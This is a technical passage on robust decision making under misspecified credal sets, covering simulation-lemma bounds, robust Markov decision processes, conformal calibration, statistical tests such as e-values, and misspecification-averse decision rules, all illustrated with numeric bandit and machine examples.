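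Ratio bounds multiply from step to step. Over 10,000 steps, a per-step ratio of 1.0001 grows to about 2.7, which may be tolerable, but a per-step ratio of 1.01 grows to more than $10^{43}$.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning researchers have a standard result on how per-step errors affect total reward. They usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it is expected to earn, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes each later step count for slightly less. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the difference between a policy's value in the model and in the true environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model has them right,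 and each step's distribution is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the truth, then

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this formula overstates the damage over long horizons. It allows fresh probability to go astray at every step, although a history that has already departed from the model can't depart from it a second time. They tracked the overlap between the two distributions instead, which shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\delta$ per step, and obtained

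$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9999 and $\delta$ at 0.0001, the largest possible value is 10,000. The original lemma permits an error of 9,999, so it guarantees almost nothing about the policy. The new bound permits an error of about 5,000. Over 10,000 undiscounted steps, the method behind the new bound permits an error of about 3,679.

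No formula with the same inputs can improve on this one. Lobel and Parr prove it with an example that has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. In the model the agent always stays in the first state, but in reality, as with the machine that breaks, it drops into the second with probability $\delta$ at each step and never returns. After 10,000 steps, 63 per cent of such machines have stopped, but the average loss is 37 per cent of the reward because many stopped late. If somebody repaired each machine one step after it broke, the average loss would be about 1 out of 10,000. So a long horizon increases the loss mainly through errors that nobody can reverse.

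*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from training models differently, not from a cleverer analysis of the gap. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) offers one promising direction. It states the lemma with an average of the per-step distances, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the model. A policy that keeps to well-modelled states can then have a small error even if the model is very poor elsewhere.

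### Robust Markov decision processes

Instead of calculating the loss afterwards, a planner can allow for the per-step error while choosing the policy. In a robust Markov decision process, each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ has its own set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions for the next state. Iyengar's planner works backwards from the last step, choosing the action with the best worst case:

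$$V_n(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} E_p\big[r(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s')\big].$$

This recursion relies on rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one state and step never limits its choices in another. Suppose each set for the machine contains every distribution within 0.0001 of the one in the model. If breakdowns are permanent, the recursion guarantees a total of about 6,321 out of 10,000, the same as the tight simulation bound. If the machine restarts after one step, the recursion guarantees about 9,999, because it uses the problem's structure as well as the size of the error.

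Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, distinguish an adversary that fixes the transition probabilities once from one that may change them at every step. Planning against the fixed adversary seems to be hard, so they solve the problem for the changing one and accept a possibly more pessimistic answer. The planner is then also protected if the true probabilities change over time, as long as they stay inside the sets. They describe their solutions as tolerating arbitrary changes "within given sets", so the guarantee again depends on the inclusion premise, which must now hold at every state and step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) builds the set from past observations so that it contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, which makes the premise more credible but does not guarantee it.

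If the true probabilities fall outside the per-step sets, the simulation lemma applies to the robust guarantee too. Rectangularity lets the planner pick the nearest member separately for each state and action, and the resulting world is one that the guarantee covers. Suppose the set allows a breakage probability of up to 0.0001 per step, but the machine's true probability is 0.0002, which is 0.0001 outside the set. The certified total is 6,321 and the true total is about 4,323. The difference of roughly 2,000 is well below the lemma's bound of 3,679, but it is almost a third of the certified total.

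### Choosing the action that the set gets wrong

All these bounds apply to a fixed policy. But a player uses the credal set to choose her policy, and that choice can lead her into situations where the set is wrong.

Suppose arm 2 truly pays with probability 0.1, and arm 1's interval is correct. The maximin player still pulls arm 2 and averages 0.1 per round, when arm 1 would have averaged at least 0.3. The basic bound still holds, since the true rate is 0.3 below the interval and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. But the bound doesn't help her choose, because she relies on the interval, and its error makes arm 2 look safer. General caution wouldn't help either, since arm 2 would still look safer if she widened both intervals by 0.2. To choose arm 1, she would have to distrust arm 2's interval in particular.

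With more options, a single mistake is more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose ninety-nine of a hundred arms pay with probability 0.3 and have intervals that correctly start at 0.3. The last arm pays with probability 0.1, but its interval starts at 0.4. The average error in the lower ends is only 0.003, and a player who chose an arm at random would expect 0.298 per round. The maximin player chooses the misjudged arm every time and expects only 0.1. An interval that starts too low is less harmful to her guarantee, because she may miss a good arm but will not count on more than that arm pays.

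Lobel and Parr bound this effect for a planner with a single model. If the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most $e$, the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best one by at most $2e$. The planner can lose $e$ because the model overvalues the policy she chose, and another $e$ because it undervalues the best one. Since $e$ is the largest error over all policies, the bound can be large even when the average error is small. In the example with a hundred arms, the largest error is 0.3, a hundred times the average. Someone who checked ten arms at random would find no error nine times out of ten, even though the maximin player would pull the one bad arm.

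### The distance is a premise too

The guarantee therefore declines gradually as the true distribution moves away from the set, but a player can use this fact only if she has a limit on the distance. Let $C_d$ be the set of all distributions within distance $d$ of some member of $C$. The basic bound amounts to a new certificate:

$$\text{if } P^* \in C_d, \text{ then } E_{P^*}[f] \ge \underline{E}_C[f] - d.$$

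Its inclusion premise is easier to satisfy than the old one, as it was when the player widened her intervals. But she can't calculate $d$ from the set, because it depends on the true distribution, which she doesn't know. She instead gets a guarantee for each bound on $d$ she is willing to assume. If she trusts the set for arm 2 to within 0.05, she can count on 0.35, and if she trusts it only to within 0.2, she can count on 0.2.

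She also has to choose how to measure distance, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a model predicts that a thermometer will read exactly 20.00 degrees, and it reads 20.01. The total variation distance between the model's prediction and a prediction of exactly 20.01 is 1, the largest possible, because a reading of 20.00 is certain under one and impossible under the other. Yet if the payoff changes by at most 0.5 per degree, the error changes it by at most 0.005. Chau and colleagues describe total variation as one of a family of measures that take the largest difference in expected value over a chosen class of payoffs. The Kantorovich metric, another member of the family, uses only payoffs that change at a limited rate, so the two predictions are close under it. It gives no such protection for a payoff that jumps, such as that of a component that works at 20.00 degrees and fails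 at 20.01.

Nor does a gradual decline have to be an even one. Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, study sets that contain every distribution up to some limit of implausibility, measured for example by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Under a condition that excludes payoffs whose worst case collapses at the slightest relaxation, the guaranteed value falls continuously as the limit rises, and it falls fastest at the start. For a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, a limit of 0.005 lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.45. Taking off another 0.05 requires a limit of about 0.02, four times as high. (A decision maker can also charge a penalty for relative entropy and set no limit at all.)

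During a run of tails in the doubling coin sequence, the true probability of heads is 0, which is 0.3 away from the nearest coin in the learner's set. The basic bound guarantees her 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 per flip. If she had allowed for a distance of only 0.05, she would have expected at least 0.25 per flip but still lost every bet in the run.

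## Drawing the boundary from data, and testing it

If a player may try the machine before the game starts, she can pull an arm many times and work out a range from the results instead of guessing the ends of the interval. The range then depends on an assumption about how the data arose.

### A confidence region

Suppose she pulls arm 2 a thousand times and it pays 600 times. Her estimate of its rate is 0.6, which luck may have made too high. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much luck can do. For $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 with the same mean $p$, the observed average $\hat p$ satisfies

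$$P(\hat p - p \ge r) \le e^{-2nr^2}.$$

She accepts a five per cent risk of error, sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for the radius:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} \approx 0.039 \quad \text{for } n = 1{,}000.$$

Her new set contains every rate from 0.561 upwards, so arm 2's lower expectation rises from 0.4 to 0.561. She would need four times as many pulls to halve the radius.

The five per cent describes the procedure, not the particular set she gets. If a thousand players ran the same trial, on average at most fifty would get a lower limit above the true rate, and they would have no way to tell that their sets were misspecified.

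The calculation also assumes that the pulls are independent and that arm 2 has the same rate in the game as in the trial. The original rules guaranteed neither, since a mechanism could reset the rate before every round. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent results would still bound the average rate during the trial, but the mechanism could lower the rate to 0.2 as soon as the game began. The player has replaced the assumption that arm 2 pays at least 0.4 with the assumption that it will keep paying as it did in the trial. She is still drawing the boundary by judgement, though she may have better grounds for the new assumption, for instance if she has looked inside the machine.

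### A ball around the observed frequencies

With more than two outcomes, she can build a set around the empirical distribution, which is the table of observed frequencies. Distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research and machine learning, often takes the worst case over a ball around the empirical distribution, meaning all distributions within some distance of it.

Suppose an arm can pay 0, 0.5 or 1, and in a thousand trial pulls these payoffs have frequencies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The average payoff is 0.65. To choose a radius in total variation distance, the player needs to limit the error for every event at once. With $K$ outcomes there are $2^K - 2$ events that are neither impossible nor certain. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding up the chances of error gives

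$$P\big(\mathrm{TV}(P^*, \hat P) \ge r\big) \le (2^K - 2)\, e^{-2nr^2}.$$

For three outcomes, a thousand pulls and a five per cent risk, $r$ is about 0.049. The worst distribution in the ball moves 0.049 of probability from the payoff of 1 to the payoff of 0, so the guarantee is about 0.601.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the average payoff alone would have given her a slightly better guarantee of 0.611, but the ball covers every payoff that depends on the same outcomes. If someone offers her a hundred different bets on the arm, she can study the data, pick the bet with the highest lower expectation and still rely on the ball, provided the sampling assumption holds. If she instead calculated a separate five per cent limit for each bet, on average up to five of the limits could be too high, and she would tend to choose a bet with one of those.

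Total variation does not suit continuous measurements such as thermometer readings, because the empirical distribution stays at a distance of 1 from any continuous one, however large the sample. A ball in the Kantorovich metric avoids this problem. If the ball instead limits the relative entropy of each candidate with respect to the empirical distribution, no candidate in it gives positive probability to an outcome not yet observed. An engineer whose test missions included no fires would get a set that rules out fires, whatever finite radius she chose.

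### Several training sets

Both constructions treat the data as a sample from one distribution. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) starts from several training sets, each with its own distribution, and builds a credal set for a new distribution that may differ from all of them. For example, hospitals in different cities could each supply one training set for a model that another hospital will use.

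One of their methods fits a distribution to each training set, lets a small fraction $\epsilon$ of its probability go anywhere, and then takes all averages of the results. The resulting set always contains the fitted distributions. Another method sets each outcome's lower probability to its smallest positive frequency in any training set. They illustrate it with a first training set of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and a second of six 5s and two 6s. Working through their bounds gives a credal set in which 4 has a probability of exactly 1/3 and 5 has at most 5/12. This set excludes the frequencies observed in the second training set, which has no 4s and is three-quarters 5s, because the method ignores frequencies of zero.

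Their main results concern a learner who then receives $n$ independent examples from the new distribution $P$ and picks, from a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, the model with the fewest errors on them. If some model in the class makes no errors under $P$, a classical theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen model's error rate is at most

$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

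With 1,000 models, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.0099. Caprio and colleagues tighten it when $P$ belongs to the credal set. Any such $P$ is an average of the set's extreme members, so a model that errs often under $P$ must err at least as often under one of them. The learner therefore needs to count only the models that err often under at least one extreme member. If there are 100 such models, the bound falls to about 0.0076.

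If the next distribution lies outside the set, the learner loses the tighter bound but still has the classical bound of 0.0099, which holds for any distribution under which some model is perfect. In this example the credal set tightened the bound only slightly, so losing that improvement matters little. But the 0.0099 bound applies only if the learner has fresh examples from the new distribution. If she trains under one member of the set and uses the model under another, Caprio and colleagues add the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between two members. With a diameter of 0.2, the bound rises to about 0.208. If the model then meets a distribution 0.1 outside the set, the basic distance bound adds another 0.1, for a total of about 0.308.

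Caprio and colleagues list the assumption that the true distribution belongs to the set among their limitations, and leave guaranteeing it to future work. They call the assumption natural when the training sets come from similar tasks, but even membership may not be enough. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, supposes that some model is perfect under one member of the set while the data come from a different member. In that case, no model may be perfect on the data, and the classical proof no longer holds. As one repair, he considers requiring a perfect model for every member, a much stronger assumption.

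### Calibrating a classifier's credal sets

For each input, such as a photograph, a credal classifier returns a set of probability distributions over the possible labels. A user may want a short list of labels that contains the right one with a probability of at least 90 per cent. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a set in which label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C at most 0.1. If the true distribution is in the set, the list of A and B contains the right label at least 90 per cent of the time. Their method finds the shortest list that reaches 90 per cent under every distribution in the set, and it includes some labels at random when that shortens the list on average.

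They call a credal set valid if it contains the true label distribution for its input. If every set is valid, every list has the required coverage, by the same conditional reasoning as for the two arms. They could test this case only on simulated data, since no practical classifier is guaranteed to produce valid sets.

A more realistic aim is validity for a known share of inputs. Javanmardi and colleagues use calibration images that many people have labelled, and treat the label frequencies as the true distribution. For each image they measure the total variation distance between those frequencies and the classifier's prediction. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent, the radius is the ninetieth smallest distance, and the credal set for a new image is a ball of that radius around the classifier's prediction. If the new image is exchangeable with the others, meaning that the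 order of the hundred images carries no information, its distance is equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the ranking, so it falls within the radius with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This is the central step of conformal prediction, and it doesn't require an accurate classifier or a particular form for the distribution.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the credal sets met their target of containing the true distribution for 90 per cent of test images, but the lists averaged 6.55 of the ten labels. With a target of 80 per cent, the average fell to 1.72. The lists reached the required coverage for 97 per cent of images at the first target and 93 per cent at the second. These rates are higher than those for the sets because a list can include enough labels even when its credal set excludes the true distribution.

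In the remaining case, nobody knows how often the sets are valid. Javanmardi and colleagues built such sets from the predictions of an ensemble of neural networks, then raised the coverage required under every member of each set until the lists achieved 90 per cent true coverage on a little over nine tenths of the calibration inputs. By the same ranking argument, the list for a new exchangeable input achieves 90 per cent true coverage with a probability of at least 90 per cent, over the random draw of both the calibration sample and the new input. The argument does not assume that any credal set contains the truth.

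They confirmed this by replacing the sets with a single distribution, the average of the ensemble, then making lists from it and calibrating them in the same way. The table gives the share of test inputs whose list reached 90 per cent coverage, with the average list length in brackets. ChaosNLI contains sentence pairs with three possible labels, and QualityMRI contains medical scans with two.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ChaosNLI | QualityMRI |
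|---|---|---|---|
| Credal sets, no calibration | 52% (1.09) | 61% (2.00) | 33% (1.36) |
| Credal sets, calibrated | 90% (1.45) | 91% (2.40) | 94% (1.93) |
| Single distribution, calibrated | 90% (1.40) | 91% (2.39) | 94% (1.93) |

The calibrated lists without credal sets succeed just as often and are no longer, so the guarantee comes from exchangeability. It can also be nearly worthless in practice. The calibrated lists for the scans contain 1.93 of the two possible labels on average, which means that most of them exclude nothing. (That collection is small, with about 31 scans for calibration and 31 for testing.)

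Without calibration, the CIFAR-10 lists contained the right label 90 per cent of the time across all images, but only about half of the images had a list with that coverage. An overall average makes this shortfall easy to miss. Javanmardi and colleagues needed images with many human labels to correct it. When they calibrated with a single label per image, the share of images with 90 per cent coverage stayed at 52 per cent.

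They also tested what happens when exchangeability fails, by calibrating on clean photographs and then adding noise to the test images. With the mildest noise, 90 per cent of the calibrated credal lists still reached the required coverage. The share fell to 68 per cent with moderate noise and 57 per cent with the strongest. The lists grew from 2.59 labels to 3.57 as the noise increased, so the credal sets reflected some of the change, but far too little. The share fell to the same 68 and 57 per cent for calibrated lists made without credal sets.

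### Testing a set that already exists

A modeller who has a set from judgement or physical theory can use data to test the hypothesis that the true distribution belongs to it. Failing to reject this hypothesis does not establish that it is true. For example, an arm that pays with probability 0.399 lies outside arm 2's original interval, but a player would need about two million pulls to distinguish it reliably from an arm that pays with probability 0.4.

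Data can still support inclusion if the truth seems to lie well inside the boundary. After 600 wins in a thousand pulls, a two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.557 to 0.643, entirely within the original 0.4 to 0.8. This is good evidence that the original interval contains the true rate, as long as the pulls were independent and the rate was constant. The player has therefore supported one set by assuming that the truth belongs to a larger one, the set of all models with independent pulls and a constant rate.

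*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) develops a test of whether a distribution belongs to a set that the modeller knows only through samples. Suppose an analyst has data from three sources and wants to know whether a fourth sample could come from some weighted average of their distributions. She splits the data and uses one part to find the weights that bring the average closest to the fourth sample. She then uses the rest to test whether the fourth sample differs from that average by more than chance would explain.

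In simulations with a five per cent limit on false rejections, Chau and colleagues found that splitting the data in fixed proportions between estimating the weights and running the test exceeded the limit even with large samples, because errors in the weights did not shrink fast enough. They therefore give estimation a larger share of the data as the sample grows. The corrected test rejects any fixed distribution outside the set once there is enough data, but the amount needed depends on how far outside the set the distribution lies, which the analyst does not know. The test also requires independent samples, and it controls false rejections only as the sample size tends to infinity.

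Classifiers are harder to test, because each input usually occurs only once, and its single label reveals little about the distribution of labels. In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) test for calibration, which is a weaker property than containing the truth. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases in which she announces a given distribution, outcomes occur with the frequencies in that distribution. If a credal set contains the truth for every input, it is possible to choose one distribution from the set for each input so that the choices are calibrated. If no such choice exists, the set must exclude the truth for at least one input.

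The converse does not hold, because a set can pass even a perfect calibration test without containing the truth. For the coin that alternates between heads and tails, a forecast of 1/2 on every flip is perfectly calibrated, since half the flips are heads. That forecast belongs to the cautious learner's set of biases from 0.3 to 0.7, so the set passes. Yet each flip's true probability of heads, given the flips before it, is 0 or 1, and both values lie outside the set.

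Jürgens and colleagues test a credal set by training a neural network to choose the best-calibrated combination of an ensemble's predictions for each input. They then simulate labels from that combination to see how much calibration error chance alone produces, and reject the set if the error on the real labels is larger. In simulations with two predictors and 400 test cases, the test detected invalid sets every time under three of the four measures of calibration error, even when the truth was only just outside the set. False rejections sometimes exceeded the chosen limit because the network did not always find the best combination. For ensembles trained on real photographs, the result depended heavily on the measure of calibration error, so passing under one measure is weak evidence even for calibration.

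### Three million trials

An engineer who has seen no failures at all can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is

$$(1-q)^n \le e^{-qn},$$

an inequality that Cuzzolin also uses in proving the classical learning bound. The right-hand side equals 0.05 when $qn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. Any rate above $3/n$ would therefore have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95 per cent, which makes $3/n$ the 95 per cent upper limit. To support a rate of one in a million, she needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and she needs about 4.7 million trials in all.

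For the machine with two redundant parts, she would need about 30,000 missions without a double failure to support the certified maximum of 0.0001. But if the shared power supply causes double failures in 0.5 per cent of missions, she would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one within 600 missions. Whole-machine trials can therefore expose a large error in the set after relatively few missions, but confirming a very small probability takes many more.

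All of this assumes that deployment resembles the trials. Suppose three million summer trials produce no failures, but one deployed mission in a hundred meets ice, which causes failure with probability 0.001. The deployed failure rate is then at least 0.00001, ten times the limit of 0.000001 that the trials support. More summer trials would lower the limit without making it more relevant to winter.

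If no event is more than $K$ times as likely in deployment as in the trials, the limit becomes $3K/n$, and with $K = 2$ she needs six million trials. But no finite $K$ can cover ice if the trials never include it. The three million trials are evidence about the distribution they sampled, and only an argument about the seasons can connect that distribution to the one the machine will meet.

### Tests during use

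The engineer or player can keep collecting data after deployment, when the true conditions apply. E-values are a convenient way to test a hypothesis with that data. *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore unlikely under the hypothesis and counts as evidence against it.

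Suppose the player wants to test whether arm 2 really pays with a probability of at least 0.4 in every round. She starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1/2 whenever the arm pays, and multiplies it by 4/3 whenever it does not. If the arm's probability of paying in some round is $p$, the expected multiplier is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{4}{3}(1-p),$$

which is exactly 1 at $p = 0.4$ and less than 1 for any larger $p$. If the hypothesis is true, the score has at most a five per cent chance of ever reaching 20, even if she checks it after every round and plays for ever.

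This test does not need independent rounds or a constant rate. The hypothesis covers every mechanism that keeps the probability at or above 0.4, including one that reacts to her choices, so rejecting it refutes the lower limit itself rather than an assumption about sampling. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a hypothesis of the same form: at each step, an event has at least a given probability, given what has happened so far.

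If arm 2 has worn down to a probability of 0.2, the score reaches 20 after roughly 35 rounds on average. But these multipliers suit a large drop. If the true probability is 0.35, the score tends to shrink, and the player would probably never notice the wear. Multipliers closer to 1 would detect that smaller drop, but only after around 570 rounds. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so she can run both tests and use their mean, though the alarm then comes somewhat later in each case than with the test suited to it.

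When a credal set has no single least favourable member, rejecting the set requires evidence against every member. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) calculates an e-value against each distribution in a finite list and takes the smallest. That minimum has an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution on the list, and so also under every average of them. The test therefore covers the whole credal set that the list generates.

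Whether a test rejects the set also depends on when the test starts. The bettor who joined the doubling coin sequence at the thirty-second flip relied on a probability of heads of at least 0.3 and lost thirty-two times in a row. If she had started a test with her first bet, multiplying her score by 9/7 for each tail and by 1/3 for each head, she could have rejected her set after twelve tails. Someone running the same test since the first flip would not have rejected it at any point in that run, because the twenty-one earlier heads had reduced the score too far for thirty-two tails to restore it.

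A run-time test also depends on the player's choices. If she always pulls arm 2, she learns nothing about arm 1, so she cannot discover that she has been too pessimistic about it. For rare catastrophes, the evidence comes too late. If an engineer has certified a catastrophe probability of one in a million per mission and a catastrophe occurs on the hundredth mission, that one event is enough to reject her set. She can get earlier warning by monitoring something more frequent, such as brief interruptions in the power supply, but she must then also assume how often an interruption leads to a catastrophe.

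## Decision rules that doubt their own set

Economists have developed decision rules that allow for misspecification even before any test could detect it. Such a rule uses the worst case over all distributions, including those outside the set, but gives a distribution less influence the farther it lies from the set.

### A penalty for distance

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision maker who has several models and suspects that none of them is exactly right, such as a policy maker choosing a climate policy using rival climate models. The paper calls these models structured because theory or evidence gives each of them an explicit motivation. All other distributions are unstructured models. Nobody proposes them as descriptions of the world, but the decision maker can use them to check how a policy would fare if the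 structured models were wrong.

If $C$ is the set of structured models and $f$ is a payoff measured in utility, the value of an option is

$$V(f) = \min_{P} \Big\{ E_P[f] + \min_{Q \in C} c(P,Q) \Big\},$$

where $P$ ranges over all distributions and the penalty $c(P,Q)$ is zero only if $P = Q$. The inner minimum finds the structured model nearest to $P$. Members of $C$ therefore carry no penalty, and other distributions carry a larger one the farther they lie from $C$. The person chooses the option with the highest value. This value never exceeds the lower expectation, because the outer minimum includes every member of $C$ at no penalty.

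The easiest version to calculate, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had proposed earlier, sets the penalty to a positive number $\lambda$ times the relative entropy. For an arm that pays with probability $p$ under $P$ and $q$ under $Q$, the relative entropy is

$$R(p\,\|\,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Arm 2's worst structured model has $q = 0.4$, so the player looks for the $p$ that minimises $p + \lambda R(p\,\|\,0.4)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

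$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.4}{0.6}\, e^{-1/\lambda}.$$

The minimising distribution thus divides the odds of a payout by $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, it lowers the arm's rate from 0.4 to about 0.197. Substituting the solution back gives the value

$$V = -\lambda \ln\big(0.4\,e^{-1/\lambda} + 0.6\big).$$

The bracket is the mean of $e^{-f/\lambda}$ under the worst structured model. The same formula works for any payoff, with the minimum taken over $C$, so the player doesn't have to list the unstructured models.

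| $\lambda$ | Rate in the minimising distribution | Value of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.398 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.376 | 0.388 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.212 |

A high $\lambda$ penalizes distance from the set heavily and so represents trust in the set. When $\lambda$ is large, $e^{-f/\lambda}$ is close to $1 - f/\lambda$, and $-\lambda$ times the logarithm of its mean is close to the expected value of $f$. The value of arm 2 therefore approaches 0.4 as $\lambda$ grows, and the rule becomes ordinary maximin in the limit. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the value of arm 2 falls towards 0, the worst payoff that the structured models allow.

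Suppose the machine also has the button that always pays 0.25. Reweighting the outcomes cannot change a constant, so the button is worth 0.25 for every $\lambda$. The player prefers arm 2 when $\lambda$ is 1 but switches to the button once $\lambda$ drops below about 0.68. With only the two arms, $\lambda$ does not affect her choice, and neither did widening both intervals by 0.2. The value of an arm that pays 1 or 0 rises with the lowest rate in its interval, so arm 2 is always worth more than arm 1.

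### The guarantee outside the set

The true distribution $P^*$ is one of the distributions in the outer minimum, so its expected reward plus its penalty is at least $V$. Writing $R(P^*\,\|\,C)$ for the relative entropy from the nearest structured model, we get

$$E_{P^*}[f] \;\ge\; V(f) - \lambda\, R(P^*\,\|\,C).$$

This inequality holds even if the true distribution lies outside the set. If arm 2 actually pays with probability 0.1, the relative entropy from 0.4 is about 0.226. With $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 0.291 − 0.226, or about 0.065, which is below the true value of 0.1.

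| $\lambda$ | Bound if the true rate is in the set | Bound if it is 0.35 | Bound if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.388 | 0.335 | −1.87 |
| 1 | 0.291 | 0.286 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.210 | 0.099 |

The high $\lambda$ gives the best bound when the set is right or nearly right, but a useless one when the set is badly wrong. At a true rate of 0.1, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.56, which makes the bound exact. But to pick that value, a player would already have to know how far the arm was from her set.

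The derivation also doesn't depend on how she chose arm 2. The bounds hold for every $\lambda$ at once, and they hold equally for a maximin player who pulls the same arm. So the penalty can change which option she picks, as it does with the button, but it cannot make any given option safer. Like the total variation bounds, it gives her a usable number only if she has some limit on the distance.

Relative entropy can also mislead about how serious an error is. Suppose an engineer's only structured model gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.000001, when the true probability is 0.001. The relative entropy is about 0.006, roughly the same as when arm 2 pays at 0.35 instead of 0.4. Whether the rule protects her depends on how large the loss is relative to $\lambda$. If all other missions have the same payoff and a catastrophe costs $L$, the minimising distribution multiplies the odds of a catastrophe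 by $e^{L/\lambda}$. A loss equal to $\lambda$ raises the odds by a factor of 2.7. The loss must be about seven times $\lambda$ to raise them a thousandfold and so match the real error.

### Ambiguity and misspecification

Maximin and the penalty are both forms of caution and are easy to confuse. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate them by giving the decision maker two rankings of her options. Her dominance relation places one option above another only if the first does at least as well under every structured model, with unstructured alternatives penalised by their distance from that model. This relation may leave many pairs unranked. Her behavioural preference ranks every pair, because she must eventually choose.

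Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires her choices to follow the dominance relation wherever it applies. Caution requires her to take a sure payoff over an uncertain option unless the dominance relation favours the uncertain one. Caution reflects her dislike of ambiguity (uncertainty about which structured model to use) and makes her judge an option by its least favourable model. Without caution, she may combine the models differently, for example by averaging over them.

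Her concern about misspecification appears in the dominance relation even if she has only one structured model. Under the standard independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if the dominance relation satisfies this axiom, she trusts her models fully and behaves as an ordinary maximin player. The same is true if it satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence, which limits the third option to a constant payoff. Allowing for doubt about the models therefore requires a still weaker axiom. Weak certainty-independence requires only that replacing one constant with another, while keeping the weights of the mixture, never changes the ranking.

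The difference appears when the stakes change. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the player prefers the button, worth 0.25, to arm 2, worth 0.212. If each option is mixed with a constant payoff of 0, with a weight of one tenth on the option, the button is worth 0.025 and the arm about 0.038, so she prefers the arm. Certainty-independence forbids this reversal. The weaker axiom allows it, and requires only that she still prefer the arm if the constant is 0.5 instead of 0, which adds 0.45 to both values. A maximin player would take arm 2 at either scale.

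The table uses arm 2 to show the two attitudes separately. It compares a player who averages evenly over all rates from 0.4 to 0.8 with one who assumes the worst rate in that range, first when both fully trust the models and then with $\lambda = 1$.

| | Full trust in the models | Concern with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the models | 0.6 | 0.484 |
| Worst model | 0.4 | 0.291 |

Ordinary maximin is the lower left entry. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a maximin player misspecification neutral, because she may well recognise that her models are wrong but ignores this when she chooses. The boundary objection can then be stated precisely as the claim that she is protected against picking the wrong member of her set, while any protection against a truth outside it is accidental.

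The axioms are meant as advice, and a person can reasonably reject some of them. Someone who thinks Levi was right about the two gambles, for instance, has no reason to accept the caution axiom. The theory also takes the set of structured models as given, so it doesn't help anyone choose better ones.

### Fixing a target instead of a penalty

Few people have a feeling for what $\lambda = 1$ means. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the decision maker for a target instead. They work with costs and measure distance from an observed distribution $\hat P$. In terms of rewards, their rule looks for the option with the smallest $k$ that satisfies

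$$E_P[f] \;\ge\; \tau - k\,\Delta(P, \hat P) \quad \text{for every distribution } P,$$

where $\tau$ is the target and $\Delta$ is the distance. They call the smallest possible $k$ the option's fragility. It is the largest shortfall from the target per unit of distance.

Suppose arm 2 paid on 600 of 1,000 trial pulls, and the player sets a target of 0.5. Long and colleagues mostly use the Kantorovich metric, which operations researchers call the Wasserstein distance. Under this metric, the average reward can fall by at most the distance. The ratio of shortfall to distance is greatest at the worst possible mean of 0, where the shortfall is 0.5 and the distance is 0.6, so the fragility $k$ is about 0.83. If the arm truly pays with probability 0.1, the distance is 0.5 and the lower bound on the average reward is 0.5 − 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.083.

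The button cannot meet a target of 0.5. If the player lowers her target to 0.25, the button meets it with a fragility of zero, while arm 2 still has a fragility of 0.42. She then takes the button, although arm 2 has been paying more than twice as much. A target is easier to understand than a penalty, but a small change in the target can change which option she chooses.

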